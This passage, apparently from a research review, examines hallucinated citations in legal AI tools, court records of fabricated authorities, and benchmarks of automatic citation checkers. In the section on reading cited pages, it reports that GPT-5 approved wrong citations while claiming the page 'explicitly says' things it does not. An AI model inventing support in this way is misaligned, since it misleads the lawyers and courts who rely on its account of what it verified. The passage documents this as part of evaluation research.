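| Link the source | LexisNexis links each citation that it can match to its data and leaves the others unlinked as a warning | Shows the reader which citations have a real document behind them |
| Decline to answer | Casetext, a company that Thomson Reuters bought in 2023, said its tool answered from known sources or not at all | Prevents a guess if the software correctly recognizes that the sources are inadequate |

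By this description, Lexis+ AI is not a closed-set system, because it can still output a citation that LexisNexis can't find. The company labels the failed citation instead of removing it. The citation may lead a lawyer to a case that isn't in the database, but she has to know what a missing link means. Links may also disappear when she copies the answer into another document.

LexisNexis (2025) adds that Lexis+ AI can draw on a law firm's own documents. Those documents can help it match the firm's style, but an internal memo lacks the authority of a court decision and may contain an old citation error.

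Removing bad citations after the text is written can leave the claims based on them in place. Magesh and colleagues saw Westlaw's tool repeat statements from overruled cases without citing those cases. They suspect that the software added citations in a second step and omitted any case with a warning flag but kept the sentence based on it. A reader would then see an unsupported claim and have no way to discover that its source was overruled. To avoid this, the software would have to delete or rewrite the sentence when it omits the citation.

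LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), an article in an online journal about legal research, advises caution in applying the 2024 results because they come from older versions of the products.

### Law students with and without a database

Audits grade the text a product writes, but lawyers normally edit that text before using it. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026), the first randomized trial of these newer tools, graded finished work instead. It compared work done with Vincent AI, which searches a legal database; with OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model without a legal database; and without AI. Both tools date from 2024.

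The 127 participants were law students at the universities of Michigan and Minnesota, according to Law Quadrangle (2025), Michigan's law school magazine. Each completed six assignments designed with the help of practicing lawyers: two with Vincent AI, two with o1-preview and two without AI. The assignments included an email to a client, a legal memo, a contract and an analysis of a complaint (the document that opens a lawsuit). The researchers randomized which tool each student used for which assignment, so stronger students or easier assignments shouldn't have favored one tool.

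| Outcome | Vincent AI (database) | o1-preview (no database) |
|---|---|---|
| Quality compared with no AI | Significantly better | Significantly better, with deeper analysis |
| Productivity gain, on five of six assignments | About 38% to 115% | 34% to 140% |
| Hallucinations compared with no AI | About the same number | More |

These productivity figures come from the March 2025 preprint of *AI-Powered Lawyering*. The journal version gives a combined range of 50% to 130%. A 100% gain could mean work of equal quality in half the time.

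vLex, the company that owns Vincent AI, gives the number of hallucinations with o1-preview as 11. If every student finished every assignment, students produced 254 pieces of work with each tool, so no more than about 4% of those written with o1-preview contained a hallucination. In its press release, vLex's *Ready for Primetime* (2025), the company says that Vincent AI produced fewer hallucinations than students working alone. The preprint calls the two numbers roughly the same, which is the safer reading because both must be small.

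The trial supports the use of a database but doesn't isolate its effect, because Vincent AI and o1-preview differ in other ways, including how they reason before answering. In a fair test, both groups would use the same model, and only one group's model could search the database. The results also reflect editing by the students, who may have caught some false citations and missed others. The students weren't preparing documents for a real court, where careful lawyers would spend more time checking.

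Two law firms and the two law schools paid for the study. OpenAI and vLex gave participants free access to their products but no money.

### ChatGPT with web search against three legal products

Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, ran a newer comparison in July 2025. Its *VLAIR* (2025) put 200 American legal research questions to ChatGPT and three specialist products: Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Law firms wrote the questions and reference answers. Lawyers from another firm answered the same questions and could use any research tool except generative AI. At least two evaluators graded each answer without knowing who or what had produced it.

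Accuracy made up 50% of the overall score, the quality of the cited sources 40% and presentation 10%. The AI products scored 74% to 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. ChatGPT was about as accurate as the legal products, with 80% against their 78% to 81%, but the legal products scored six points higher on average for their sources.

ChatGPT used web search by default, so the test did not show how it answers from memory alone. Its output was still open-world, drawing on whatever it could find online. When it couldn't find a judgment or law, it sometimes reported this and then answered from memory. Evaluators gave some of those answers partial credit. Kalai and colleagues warn about this fallback in models that search.

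The 80% doesn't mean that one answer in five contained an error, although LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) reads it that way. Evaluators awarded up to three points for accuracy, and an answer with minor errors or omissions could earn two. An average of 80% could come from 80 perfect answers and 20 worthless ones. It could also come from 40 perfect answers and 60 with small flaws:

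(40 × 3 + 60 × 2) ÷ (100 × 3) = 80%

The share of imperfect answers could therefore be anywhere from 20% to 60%. The source score doesn't provide a fabrication rate either, because an answer with no citations and an answer with only invented ones would both receive zero.

The lawyers scored lower overall, but their answers tended to be short and often earned only partial credit because they left out parts of the reference answer. The lawyers received fewer zeros than the AI products and did better on four of the ten question types. On one California question, they got full marks for recognizing that "sponsor" and "broker" referred to selling securities, while the AI products treated it as a real estate question or missed the right law.

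The test also made finding sources easier than usual, because each question specified where to search (for example, "California primary law"). But it allowed no follow-up questions, which made the task harder.

The largest research companies are missing from the results, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*. Vendors could withdraw before publication, and at least one major company took part and then kept its results private, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). If companies withdraw mainly when they do badly, the published scores will make legal products look better than they are. Vals also discloses that at least one participant is its customer.

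Midpage now offers its research service inside ChatGPT, so users can combine the two kinds of product. Vals tested only the standalone version of Midpage, so its results don't show whether the combination would have better sources than ChatGPT alone.

### What lawyers gain and give up

A small, carefully edited collection can make a tool much less useful. Ask Practical Law AI had more than 90,000 guides and other resources to search, but it gave no complete answer to most of the Stanford questions. With a large collection, a tool can present a minor decision as an important one. Lexis+ AI offered *Luther v. Locke* as a notable opinion, but it was an unpublished ruling that almost no other case had cited. Including unpublished decisions helps lawyers who need them, but the tool should rank them by authority as well as by how closely they match the question.

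In the Vals test, recent law was the only category in which ChatGPT had better sources than the legal products. One question asked which states require hospitals to use a uniform application for financial assistance. Colorado's program ended on July 1, 2025, while Vals was collecting answers. ChatGPT correctly named the two remaining states, though it cited only an article and not the laws. None of the legal products mentioned Colorado or found all the relevant states.

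A model without search does worse on recent changes in the law. LLRX reports that OpenAI's o3 applied the *Chevron* doctrine, a rule about deferring to government agencies, in a law school exam. The Supreme Court had overruled *Chevron* in June 2024, a month after the model's training data ended. Searching a database fixes this only if the company adds new decisions promptly and the search ranks them above the old ones.

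Errors are also more likely outside the best-covered places. LLRX cites a study by Curran and colleagues that gave three general models from 2024 the same legal scenarios and changed only the location. The models hallucinated in 45% of answers for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney. A local database should help, but searching several databases at once is difficult. In the Vals test, scores averaged 14 points lower on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction. ChatGPT was the only participant whose average didn't fall, though with so few questions that may be chance.

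Refusals slow lawyers down, but they are easier to deal with than false answers. A lawyer who gets no answer about who wrote an opinion will open the case and look, but she may never check a wrong name. Ask Practical Law AI's high refusal rate is therefore a weakness in a general research tool, but better than 128 guesses would have been. A refusal is most helpful when it indicates whether the tool found nothing relevant or doesn't cover that area of law.

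Checking takes up part of the time that these tools save. Dahn writes that even with an error rate of 1%, lawyers would have to check every answer, because they can't tell in advance which ones are wrong. Suppose an answer cites six cases, each takes five minutes to check, and two prove irrelevant. The check takes half an hour, but the lawyer would have had to read the four useful cases anyway, so the tool's errors add only ten minutes. If the tool saved her an hour of searching, she still saves 50 minutes. According to Stanford HAI, however, the law firm Paul Weiss tested an AI product for nearly a year and a half without producing definite measurements of the time saved, because checking was so laborious.

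Whether a specialist subscription is worth the extra money depends on the task and on what the buyer already has. Vals describes general chatbots as cheaper and easier to obtain. The specialist products had better sources in its test, which may matter a great deal for a court document but very little for a first look at an unfamiliar subject. A firm that already pays for a case database and citator can use them to check a chatbot's citations. For a buyer who has neither, the database may be the most valuable part of the subscription.

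It is still unclear how much linked citations affect users' behavior. Magesh and colleagues worry that links make people trust answers too much, while Dahn expects links to make checking easier. Grading answers can't settle this, because the effect depends on whether people open the links and what they do next. Researchers could give two groups of lawyers identical answers that include a few citations that don't support the claims they're attached to, link the citations for only one group, and count how many errors each group catches.

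## What court records show

Court decisions are the main evidence of how often fabricated citations reach judges. *Commit or Abstain* (Demir, 2026) cites a public database that, on October 19, 2026, listed 2,203 matters involving AI-generated falsehoods, 1,264 of them from 2026. The decisions often explain in detail which errors got past the lawyers and how someone noticed them. They can't show how often models make such errors, because nobody counts the court documents written with AI, and unnoticed errors leave no record.

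### The Charlotin database

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, maintains the database *AI Hallucination Cases*. He says he includes a decision if the court discusses AI use more than in passing and finds or implies that a party relied on hallucinated material. He also includes some decisions in which someone alleged AI use but the court didn't confirm it, which he calls a judgment call. He doesn't try to track every fake citation or every use of AI in court.

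Three early entries show how much the contents vary. In *Nash v. Director of Public Prosecutions* (2023), an Australian appeal court found that a man without a lawyer had cited fictitious authorities, and suggested only that a program such as ChatGPT may have helped him. An entry from Manchester relies on a news report, and it is unclear whether any court ruled. In a Brazilian entry, a lawyer filed a fable that he had written with ChatGPT, and the entry lists no invented case. The total number of entries is therefore larger than the number of decisions about fabricated citations.

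The database held 116 cases from 12 countries in late May 2025, according to Willison's blog post *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025). By May 17, 2026, it held 1,455. Charlotin added 729 more by October 10, or about five a day, though some of these may be older decisions that he had only just found.

Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analyzed a copy of the database that it downloaded on October 12. The copy listed 2,184 cases from dozens of countries, including 1,492 (68%) from the United States. In 885 of the American cases (59%), the party at fault was representing itself. Another 587 (39%) involved a lawyer, with 4 in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025, and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached its hundredth suspected or confirmed case in late October.

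These shares don't show that people without lawyers make more errors per document. They may simply use AI more often, and Liu and colleagues point out that people without lawyers lack access to the commercial databases lawyers use to check citations. The high American share may also partly reflect how many American decisions are easy to find online.

Liu and colleagues at Princeton compiled more than 1,000 filings, which also show steady growth, but this isn't independent confirmation because the researchers merged their data with Charlotin's. Charlotin also counts decisions rather than filings, and one decision may deal with several filings.

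### Which errors the entries record

Charlotin records the types of error in each entry. For *Mata v. Avianca*, he lists ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases. One entry can count toward all three types, so the percentages of entries containing each type can add up to more than 100%.

According to Demir, 933 of the 2,203 entries (42%) include a misgrounded citation, meaning a citation to a real authority that doesn't support the point. In an analysis of incidents up to mid-December 2025, published by Social Science Space, fabricated citations were the most common type, ahead of misrepresented precedents and false quotations.

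These two sources can't show whether the mix of error types has changed, because one gives a single total and the other a ranking. Anyone can download the database and count the types by year, but some early entries describe the errors in words and would need recoding first. A change would also be hard to interpret. If misgrounded citations became more common in the records, lawyers might be checking only that their cases exist, or judges might be reading the cited cases more carefully.

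### *Lacey v. State Farm*: errors from a mix of tools

Jackie Lacey's lawsuit against the insurer State Farm produced an unusually complete list of the errors in one brief, because the judge made her lawyers check every citation. In April 2025, Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge whom the court had appointed to handle disputes over evidence, looked up several of the cited cases on Westlaw. He could not find *Booth v. Allstate*. He did find *National Steel Products Co. v. Superior Court*, but not the long passage the brief quoted from it. He asked the lawyers about these two citations, and the same day they filed a new version that fixed both but still contained about half a dozen other errors.

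In a 2025 order filed in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, Wilner found that about 9 of the brief's 27 citations were wrong in some way. One of the lawyers, Trent Copeland, listed ten problems under oath, including minor ones that AI may not have caused.

| Problem | Citations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The case appears not to exist | 2 | *Booth v. Allstate*; *Davis v. City of Santa Ana* |
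| The case is real, but the quotation is false or shouldn't be in quotation marks | 6 | A line about using privilege "as both a sword and a shield", attributed to *Lipton v. Superior Court* |
| Only the pinpoint is wrong | 2 | *Wellpoint Health Networks*, page 119 instead of 123 |

Most of the problems were in citations to real cases. Wilner's first order named *Booth* but not *Davis*, so even a judge who was looking up cases at first missed one of the two invented ones.

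Copeland had prepared an outline using CoCounsel and Westlaw's AI tool, which are products for lawyers, and Gemini, Google's general chatbot. Lawyers at a second firm put his research into the brief without checking it or knowing that it came from AI. Copeland could not say whether a tool had supplied false information or he had copied something incorrectly. *Lacey* therefore doesn't establish that a legal research product invented a case, although people could easily cite it as if it did.

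Other records also involve legal products. Vaquill reports that a lawyer in *Farris*, a 2026 federal appeal, admitted using CoCounsel. Demir mentions *Mercante v. Tarzia*, an October 2026 decision about filings whose author took legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. The 2024 Stanford audit found the same weakness in an earlier Westlaw tool, which often misdescribed real cases.

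### *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*: invented cases on both sides

In *Withers*, a Mississippi dispute over legal fees, the city's lawyers cited four nonexistent cases and their opponents cited two. Judge Sharion Aycock discovered this herself when she could not find the cases. In December 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi ordered the lawyers to bring two copies of each case to a hearing (*Order to Show Cause*, 2025). All four lawyers first learned from this order that their own filings contained invented cases. Courts normally rely on each side to check the other's authorities, but here neither side seems to have raised the problem.

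One of the invented cases, *Buckner v. Walker*, has the case number 1:19-CV-146-SA-DAS. The letters "SA", which also appear in the *Withers* case number, are Aycock's initials. The false citation therefore seems to attribute the decision to the judge who was reading it.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi's *Sanctions Order* of June 2026 describes the tools two lawyers used. Kathleen Wilson, who represented Withers, used First Drafts, a program for drafting legal documents. Kathryn Williams, who represented the city, used research software built for the places where her Texas firm usually practiced. Williams first told Judge Aycock that those places did not include Mississippi, then said the software was supposed to cover the region. Aycock found that Williams had known it wasn't designed for Mississippi law.

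Williams filed four citations to Mississippi decisions that don't exist. Software that could only return cases from a fixed collection would have produced a real case from another state, or nothing, if it had no suitable Mississippi case. Unless someone altered the citations before she filed them, her software must have been able to write citations freely. The order doesn't name the software or explain how it works, so we can't tell whether it searched a database first.

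The judge's search showed only that some of the cited cases did not exist. Withers's local lawyer, Shauncey Hunter Ridgeway, then had every citation checked in his filings made after the case moved to Mississippi. The review found misstatements of law, a fake quotation, and another use of one of the invented cases. Without it, the court record would have shown only the invented cases.

### *Leiske v. Kidd*: removing only the quotation marks

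In January 2026, the plaintiffs in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware case about the payment of legal fees, filed a brief with fabricated quotations. The defendants' lawyers identified the problem five days later, and the plaintiffs' lawyer, Richard Rollo, filed a correction the next day. Judge Lori Will, who dealt with the brief, explains in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (2026) that the correction removed the quotation marks from the false statements of law but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

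She gives *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* as an example. The corrected brief still cited this real decision for the principle that people who manage a company for others almost always have financial interests aligned with it. *Perconti* is about using corporate funds for personal benefit and contains no such principle.

In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa describes the cited cases as real, and Rollo told the court the same. But Will's order also refers to fictitious and nonexistent citations without listing them, so the original brief may have included invented references too.

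By removing the quotation marks, the correction turned a false quotation into a misgrounded citation, which is harder to catch. Failing to find the sentence in the judgment no longer exposes the error, because the sentence may be a fair summary in different words.

Brinsa reports that Rollo had used Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool, to help draft and condense arguments. He left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. His firm, whose AI subcommittee he chaired, required an experienced lawyer to review AI output. Using a search tool didn't prevent the errors, though it is unclear whether the tool retrieved any of the misdescribed cases.

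The same court had dealt with a similar problem a year earlier. In *An v. Archblock*, the Delaware Court of Chancery (2025) found that a man representing himself had attributed a sentence about pausing the exchange of evidence to a real decision, *Deutsch v. ZST Digital Networks*. *Deutsch* was about an arrest warrant, and the judge could not find the sentence in any court's decisions.

### Errors in judges' own rulings

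Judges can repeat false citations or introduce them. Wilner wrote that the authorities cited in *Lacey* had persuaded or at least intrigued him, and that he had almost included them in an order.

In July 2025, Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programs. His order named parties who weren't in the lawsuit, misquoted the law and referred to cases that don't appear to exist, according to a news report reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal Judge's Order "Lists Incorrect Parties," Includes "Wrong Quotes" and Nonexistent Cases* (2025). Wingate withdrew the order on the same day that Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey withdrew an unrelated opinion, which contained fake quotations and misstated the outcomes of cases, according to the ABA Journal's *After second federal judge withdraws error-riddled ruling, litigants seek explanation*. That October,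 both judges acknowledged in letters to Senator Charles Grassley that their staff had used AI.

Such rulings could also weaken the protection that a fixed collection offers. A database may include a flawed ruling because it is a real document, and a closed-set system could then cite it correctly as authority for something false. Invented cases can also enter a database. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes how Westlaw and Lexis at first took in the text of *Varghese*, the fake decision ChatGPT wrote, from the court record in *Mata*. A closed set guarantees only that a case is in the collection, so the publisher has to keep false material out.

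### Errors that leave no record

An error enters these records only if the judge notices it or someone reports it, and the court then discusses it in writing. Fabricated cases are the most likely to be recorded because a failed lookup exposes them. Suppose a year's filings contain 1,000 fabricated citations and 3,000 misgrounded ones, and courts discuss 6% of the first group and 1% of the second. The records would show 60 fabricated citations and 30 misgrounded ones, so fabrication would look twice as common as misgrounding when it was actually a third as common.

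The 42% of entries with a misgrounded authority may therefore understate the problem. Many of these errors were probably found only because someone couldn't find a cited case and then checked the rest of the document, as happened in *Withers*. A brief that misdescribes real cases but cites no invented ones is much less likely to attract attention.

The records also provide little evidence about which tools are safest. In Vaquill's count of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, the field for the AI tool reads "Implied" in 321 and "Unidentified" in 145, together 79%. Only 117 entries name a tool. About 57 of these mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers. Social Science Space notes that even Grammarly, a writing assistant, is among the named tools. We can't turn these counts into error rates without knowing how many filings lawyers prepared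 with each tool.

Sometimes it isn't clear that AI was involved. In *State v. Smith*, decided on December 4, 2026, Nebraska's Supreme Court found two fictitious citations in a criminal appeal. The lawyer could not explain them but denied using generative AI to write that section, and the court did not determine where they came from. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that a tracker run by the company Axis Intelligence listed the case as an AI incident anyway. Invented citations are also older than language models, as Liu and colleagues show with an example from a 2009 federal case in Puerto Rico.

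A lawyer's explanation may also be false. Brinsa describes a federal prosecutor who said he had filed a draft containing fabricated quotations by mistake. He didn't disclose that the quotations came from an AI tool. Justice Department investigators later found that he had knowingly violated his duty to be honest with the court. If the court had accepted his explanation, the errors might never have appeared in a database of AI cases.

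### Why the count can rise while models improve

The number of recorded cases depends on how often models are wrong, how many people use AI, how many citations they file and how many errors courts catch. The numbers below are invented to show how these factors combine. In this example, errors are independent and nobody checks the citations before filing.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Filings written with AI | 10,000 | 40,000 |
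| Citations per filing | 10 | 15 |
| Share of citations that are false | 5% | 2% |
| Filings with at least one false citation | 40%, or about 4,000 | 26%, or about 10,500 |
| Share of those filings that lead to a recorded decision | 5% | 10% |
| Recorded decisions | about 200 | about 1,050 |

About 40% of filings contain a false citation in the first year (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and about 26% in the second (1 − 0.98¹⁵). The model's error rate falls by more than half, yet the number of recorded decisions rises fivefold. If courts caught only 5% of these filings in both years, the number of recorded decisions would still rise to about 520.

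Two of these changes are realistic. Liu and colleagues found that newer ChatGPT models write more citations per document, and they expect cheaper drafting to increase the number of filings. Courts may also have become better at spotting false citations since *Mata*, though the records can't confirm this. The growth of the database therefore shows that courts have more false citations to deal with, but it is compatible with rising, steady or falling error rates.

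The dates also make it hard to link the count to particular models, because entries carry the date of the decision, which may come long after the filing. The *Withers* briefs date from late 2025, but the sanctions order came in June 2026. Many decisions from 2026 must therefore concern text generated by older models.

A better estimate would require a random sample of filings from each year, including years before ChatGPT, and a check of every citation in them. This would catch errors that no judge or opponent had noticed, and the older filings would show how many errors lawyers made without AI. It would also provide the total number of citations, which the court records lack, but it wouldn't identify the tool behind each error.

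## Tests of automatic citation checking

Judges and opposing lawyers found the false citations in these records mostly by looking them up, and software can do the same before filing. The model writes freely, and the checker then tests each citation against a fixed collection, so this approach combines the two settings. The best recent systems catch nearly every invented case and most false quotations. They often miss wrong pinpoint citations, and they raise many false alarms, some because the collection lacks a real case.

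### Checking a citation step by step

Free Law Project, the nonprofit behind CourtListener, runs a free lookup service for case citations. Lissner (2024), in *Combat Hallucinations and Look Up Citations with our New API*, presented it as a guardrail for people who use AI to write legal text. The service covered nearly ten million citations at that time. Free Law Project's current documentation, *Citation Lookup and Verification API*, lists 18,119,492.

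A user can submit up to 64,000 characters of text, or about 50 pages. The software extracts every string that looks like a case citation and normalizes it, so "576 US 644" becomes "576 U.S. 644". Some abbreviations are ambiguous. The "H." in "1 H. 150" could mean any of three old series of reports, two of which have a case at that page. The software rejects "33 Umbrella 422" because no reporter has that name. It then looks up each normalized citation and reports whether it found one match, several or none.

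The service returns the name of any case it finds, but the user's software has to compare that name with the one in the document. The remaining steps require the text of the judgment.

| Step | Error it can catch |
|---|---|
| Normalize the reporter's name | Fabricated citation to a reporter that doesn't exist |
| Look up volume and page | Other fabricated citations |
| Compare name, court and year | Mismatched citation |
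| Search the judgment for the quoted words | False quotation |
| Read the cited page | Wrong pinpoint |
| Judge whether the case supports the sentence | Misgrounded citation |
| Check how later courts treated the case | Overruled authority |

None of these steps catches an omitted authority, because the checker starts from the citations in the document. For Australian citations, the checker detects fabrications mainly by comparing names.

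Automatic checkers can make mistakes even in the early steps. LawNext's *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI* (2025) describes a journalist's test of a checker built on CourtListener. The checker caught the citations he had made up, but it gave the same warning for real cases that had only a Westlaw number. It also rejected some valid citations because the brief abbreviated the case name. Short-form citations can also cause errors. In one test by Liu and colleagues, a brief cited "130 S. Ct. at 608-09", which gives only the pinpoint pages. The lookup found nothing at page 608 because the case, *Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter*, starts on page 599.

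### The LePhantomCite benchmark

Liu and colleagues built LePhantomCite to measure how well AI systems carry out the whole procedure. It has 1,300 short texts containing 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 have an error. A thousand of the texts are excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers could have used ChatGPT. The researchers planted errors in half of these excerpts.

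Language models wrote the other 300 texts, each stating a case's main holding, for Dahl and colleagues' study. Of these, 115 had passed that study's consistency check, but Liu and colleagues checked all 300 against Westlaw and found only 42 correct.

The researchers tested five models with and without tools for searching CourtListener and the web. With the tools, a model could take up to 30 steps per text and kept a running list of what it had verified. They also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the 2026 model Opus 4.8 and similar tools. Recall is the share of errors a system flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. The results come from 390 texts set aside for testing.

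| System | Recall: with search / without | Precision: with search / without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 84.4% / 58.2% | 40.8% / 36.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | 66.9% / 43.5% | 16.9% / 25.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 65.0% / 31.5% | 28.9% / 45.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 55.1% / 30.7% | 21.1% / 14.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.1% / 35.1% | 12.0% / 14.6% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 (2026) | 62.8% / not tested | 76.1% / not tested |

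Search raised recall for all five models but lowered precision for three. Searching gives a model more information, but also more chances to misread a failed search.

GPT-5 found more errors than Claude Code but raised many more false alarms, so the choice between them depends on how much trouble a false alarm causes. The published percentages imply that the test texts contain 314 errors. GPT-5 found 265 of them and raised about 385 false alarms, while Claude Code found about 197 and raised about 62.

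The next table shows recall by error type for three of the systems. The number of errors of each type is again inferred from the percentages.

| Type of error | Number | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 31 | 100% | 100% | 93.5% |
| Mismatched | 57 | 100% | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong pinpoint | 53 | 52.8% | 18.9% | 3.6% |
| False quotation | 42 | 95.2% | 78.6% | 71.7% |
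| Misgrounded | 131 | 83.2% | 60.3% | 66.4% |

The paper reports Claude Code's recall as 3.6% with a margin of error of 14 points, which can't be right because recall can't fall below zero. The 3.6% is consistent with the agent's overall recall, so the mistake is probably in the margin.

Perfect recall on fabricated citations is less impressive than it looks, because Liu and colleagues invented the reporter as well as the numbers, as in "446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183". A program could reject these citations at the normalizing step without looking up any case. Fabrications in practice often use a real reporter and a plausible page, as with *Varghese*, at 925 F.3d 1339. The perfect scores on mismatched citations are better evidence, because the name and the reference each belonged to a real case.

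The false quotations were harder to detect than many real misquotations because the researchers replaced only a word or two with synonyms. In one, "falls within those carve-outs" became "resides within those exclusions". GPT-5 caught 40 of the 42 false quotations. It used more than a third of its steps to search inside judgments it had already found, while Qwen3-8B, the weakest model, used almost half its steps to look up citations.

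GPT-5 also flagged errors that nobody had planted. One brief cited 216 F.3d 659 where the case is at 276 F.3d 659, and others misspelled the parties' names. The researchers confirmed 17 such errors and added them to the answer key. This favors GPT-5 a little, because they looked for extra errors only where GPT-5 had flagged one.

Of the 49 errors GPT-5 missed, 18 were in texts where it ran out of steps, and 15 involved failures such as stopping early or answering in the wrong format. It looked up the same citation twice in 40% of the texts. More steps would probably raise its recall, but real documents are much longer than the test texts, which averaged 3.5 citations and took GPT-5 about 15 steps each. At that rate, the longest brief the researchers collected, which has more than 1,000 citations, would take over 4,000 steps, though looking up each case only once could save some.

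Liu and colleagues acknowledge that short excerpts with planted errors may not represent real filings. They recommend treating the benchmark as a lower bound on how hard it is to check citations.

### Real cases that the database lacks

The test texts include 132 correct citations that CourtListener's lookup can't find. Most such citations have only a Westlaw or Lexis number. CourtListener may hold the judgment but not the number that a commercial publisher gave it. The systems differed widely in how many of the 132 they flagged as false.

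| System | Share flagged as false |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 62.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 40.9% |
| GPT-5 | 25.0% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 10.9% |

A real case may be missing from a collection. A closed-set research tool using that collection won't find the case, and a checker using it will wrongly flag a lawyer's citation to the case as fabricated.

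GPT-5 did better than Gemini because it checked sources other than CourtListener. When CourtListener had no entry for *Walters v. Benedict College*, 2006 WL 644442, GPT-5 searched the web and found a federal court document that cited the case with the same Westlaw number. It verified 40 of the 132 citations through other sources and left 33 undecided. Claude Code tended to search for the text of the judgment instead, which can show that the case exists but doesn't check the Westlaw number.

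Both methods could let false citations through. In 2006, a citation's appearance in another court document was good evidence that it was real, but fabricated citations now appear in briefs and even in judges' orders. Leaving citation numbers unchecked can also miss false citations, because real filings contain false numbers. Liu and colleagues mention a Pennsylvania lawyer who cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* with a Westlaw number that belongs to a New York case.

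The benchmark can't measure this risk well. The researchers altered only citations that CourtListener had, and they used nonexistent reporters in their fabricated citations. A checker that accepted every Westlaw number it couldn't find would therefore raise fewer false alarms and miss almost nothing in this test, but it would miss every invented Westlaw number in a real brief.

Missing cases also explain fewer of the false alarms than the paper suggests. Liu and colleagues attribute a substantial share of the weaker models' false alarms to them, but Gemini's recall and precision imply more than 1,000 false alarms, and it flagged only 87 of the missing citations. The true share is hard to calculate because one missing case can set off several alarms, for its name, its quotation and the statement it supports, but most of Gemini's false alarms probably had other causes.

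### Why most warnings can be false

A checker's precision depends on how common errors are in the documents it reads. If *p* is the share of citations that are false, *r* the share of false citations that the checker flags, and *f* the share of sound citations that it flags, then:

precision = *p* × *r* ÷ (*p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

Suppose a checker looks only for fabricated and mismatched citations and flags all of them, so *r* is 1. Suppose also that its only false alarms are real cases missing from CourtListener. The lookup failed for about 10% of the citations (2,854 of 27,949) in the briefs that Liu and colleagues collected. A simple checker flags all of these, so *f* is 10%. A more careful one flags a quarter of them, as GPT-5 did, so *f* is 2.5%.

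| Share of citations that are false | Precision, simple checker | Precision, careful checker |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, about the share with errors in LePhantomCite | 77% | 93% |
| 6.57%, the rate for GPT-5.1 (2025) | 41% | 74% |
| 1.23%, the rate for GPT-4o (August 2024) | 11% | 33% |
| 0.1%, an invented figure for careful lawyers | 1% | 4% |

In the third row, about 12 of the 1,000 citations are false. The simple checker flags all 12, but it also flags 99 of the 988 real ones because CourtListener lacks those cases. Only 12 of its 111 warnings are correct, although the checker is no worse than in the first row.

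The precision scores from LePhantomCite would fall in the same way. If errors were a tenth as common and the number of false alarms stayed the same, Claude Code's precision would drop from 76% to about 24% and GPT-5's from 41% to about 6%.

A checker with 11% precision can still save time. A law clerk checking whether 1,000 cited cases exist would have to look up only 111 by hand. But a court that screened every filing this way and treated each warning as a finding would mostly be questioning people who had cited real cases. A checker should therefore report "not found" separately from "found under a different name", because the second is much stronger evidence of an error.

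### Reading the cited page

Liu and colleagues attribute the poor pinpoint results largely to missing page numbers, which often appear only in the commercial databases. About 20% of the judgments their systems retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. In a blog post about an earlier version of the experiment, they blamed a lack of information, not the models' ability.

A later test suggests that ability matters as well. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, gave models a passage and the text of the page it cites, and asked whether the page supports the passage. The test used about 2,000 citations from court opinions and 750 from briefs. Verma left some unchanged and altered others by replacing the cited case or changing only the page number.

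The 14 model configurations, from 2024 to 2026, caught 93% to 100% of the citations to a random wrong case. When the wrong case came from the same opinion, and so usually concerned related law, they caught 74% to 93%. When the citation gave the right case but the wrong page, they caught only 37% to 61% in opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs, so page numbers alone would not solve the problem.

One altered citation pointed to page 371 of a case about Donald Trump's casinos for the principle that courts must read statements in context, but that page is about competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 approved the citation and said that the page "explicitly says" something that isn't there. It invented support in this way for about two-thirds of the wrong pages it accepted, which would reassure a lawyer who read only the explanation.

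An ordinary text search, which needs no legal judgment, would have caught many of these misses. Most of the altered citations came with a quotation, and in 92% of those that GPT-5 wrongly accepted, the quoted words weren't on the page. It makes sense to check quotations with a text search and use the model only to judge whether the source supports the claim.

Verma also tried a stricter prompt, instructing the models to look for the quoted words and not to accept a page merely because it was on the same topic. The table shows its effect on the results for court opinions.

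| Model | Wrong pages caught: normal / strict prompt | Sound citations flagged: normal / strict prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.6% / 77.5% | 34.9% / 49.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.2% / 77.9% | 11.9% / 36.4% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 59.8% / 73.2% | 13.1% / 19.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% / 67.7% | 11.0% / 13.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% / 51.5% | 4.1% / 5.1% |
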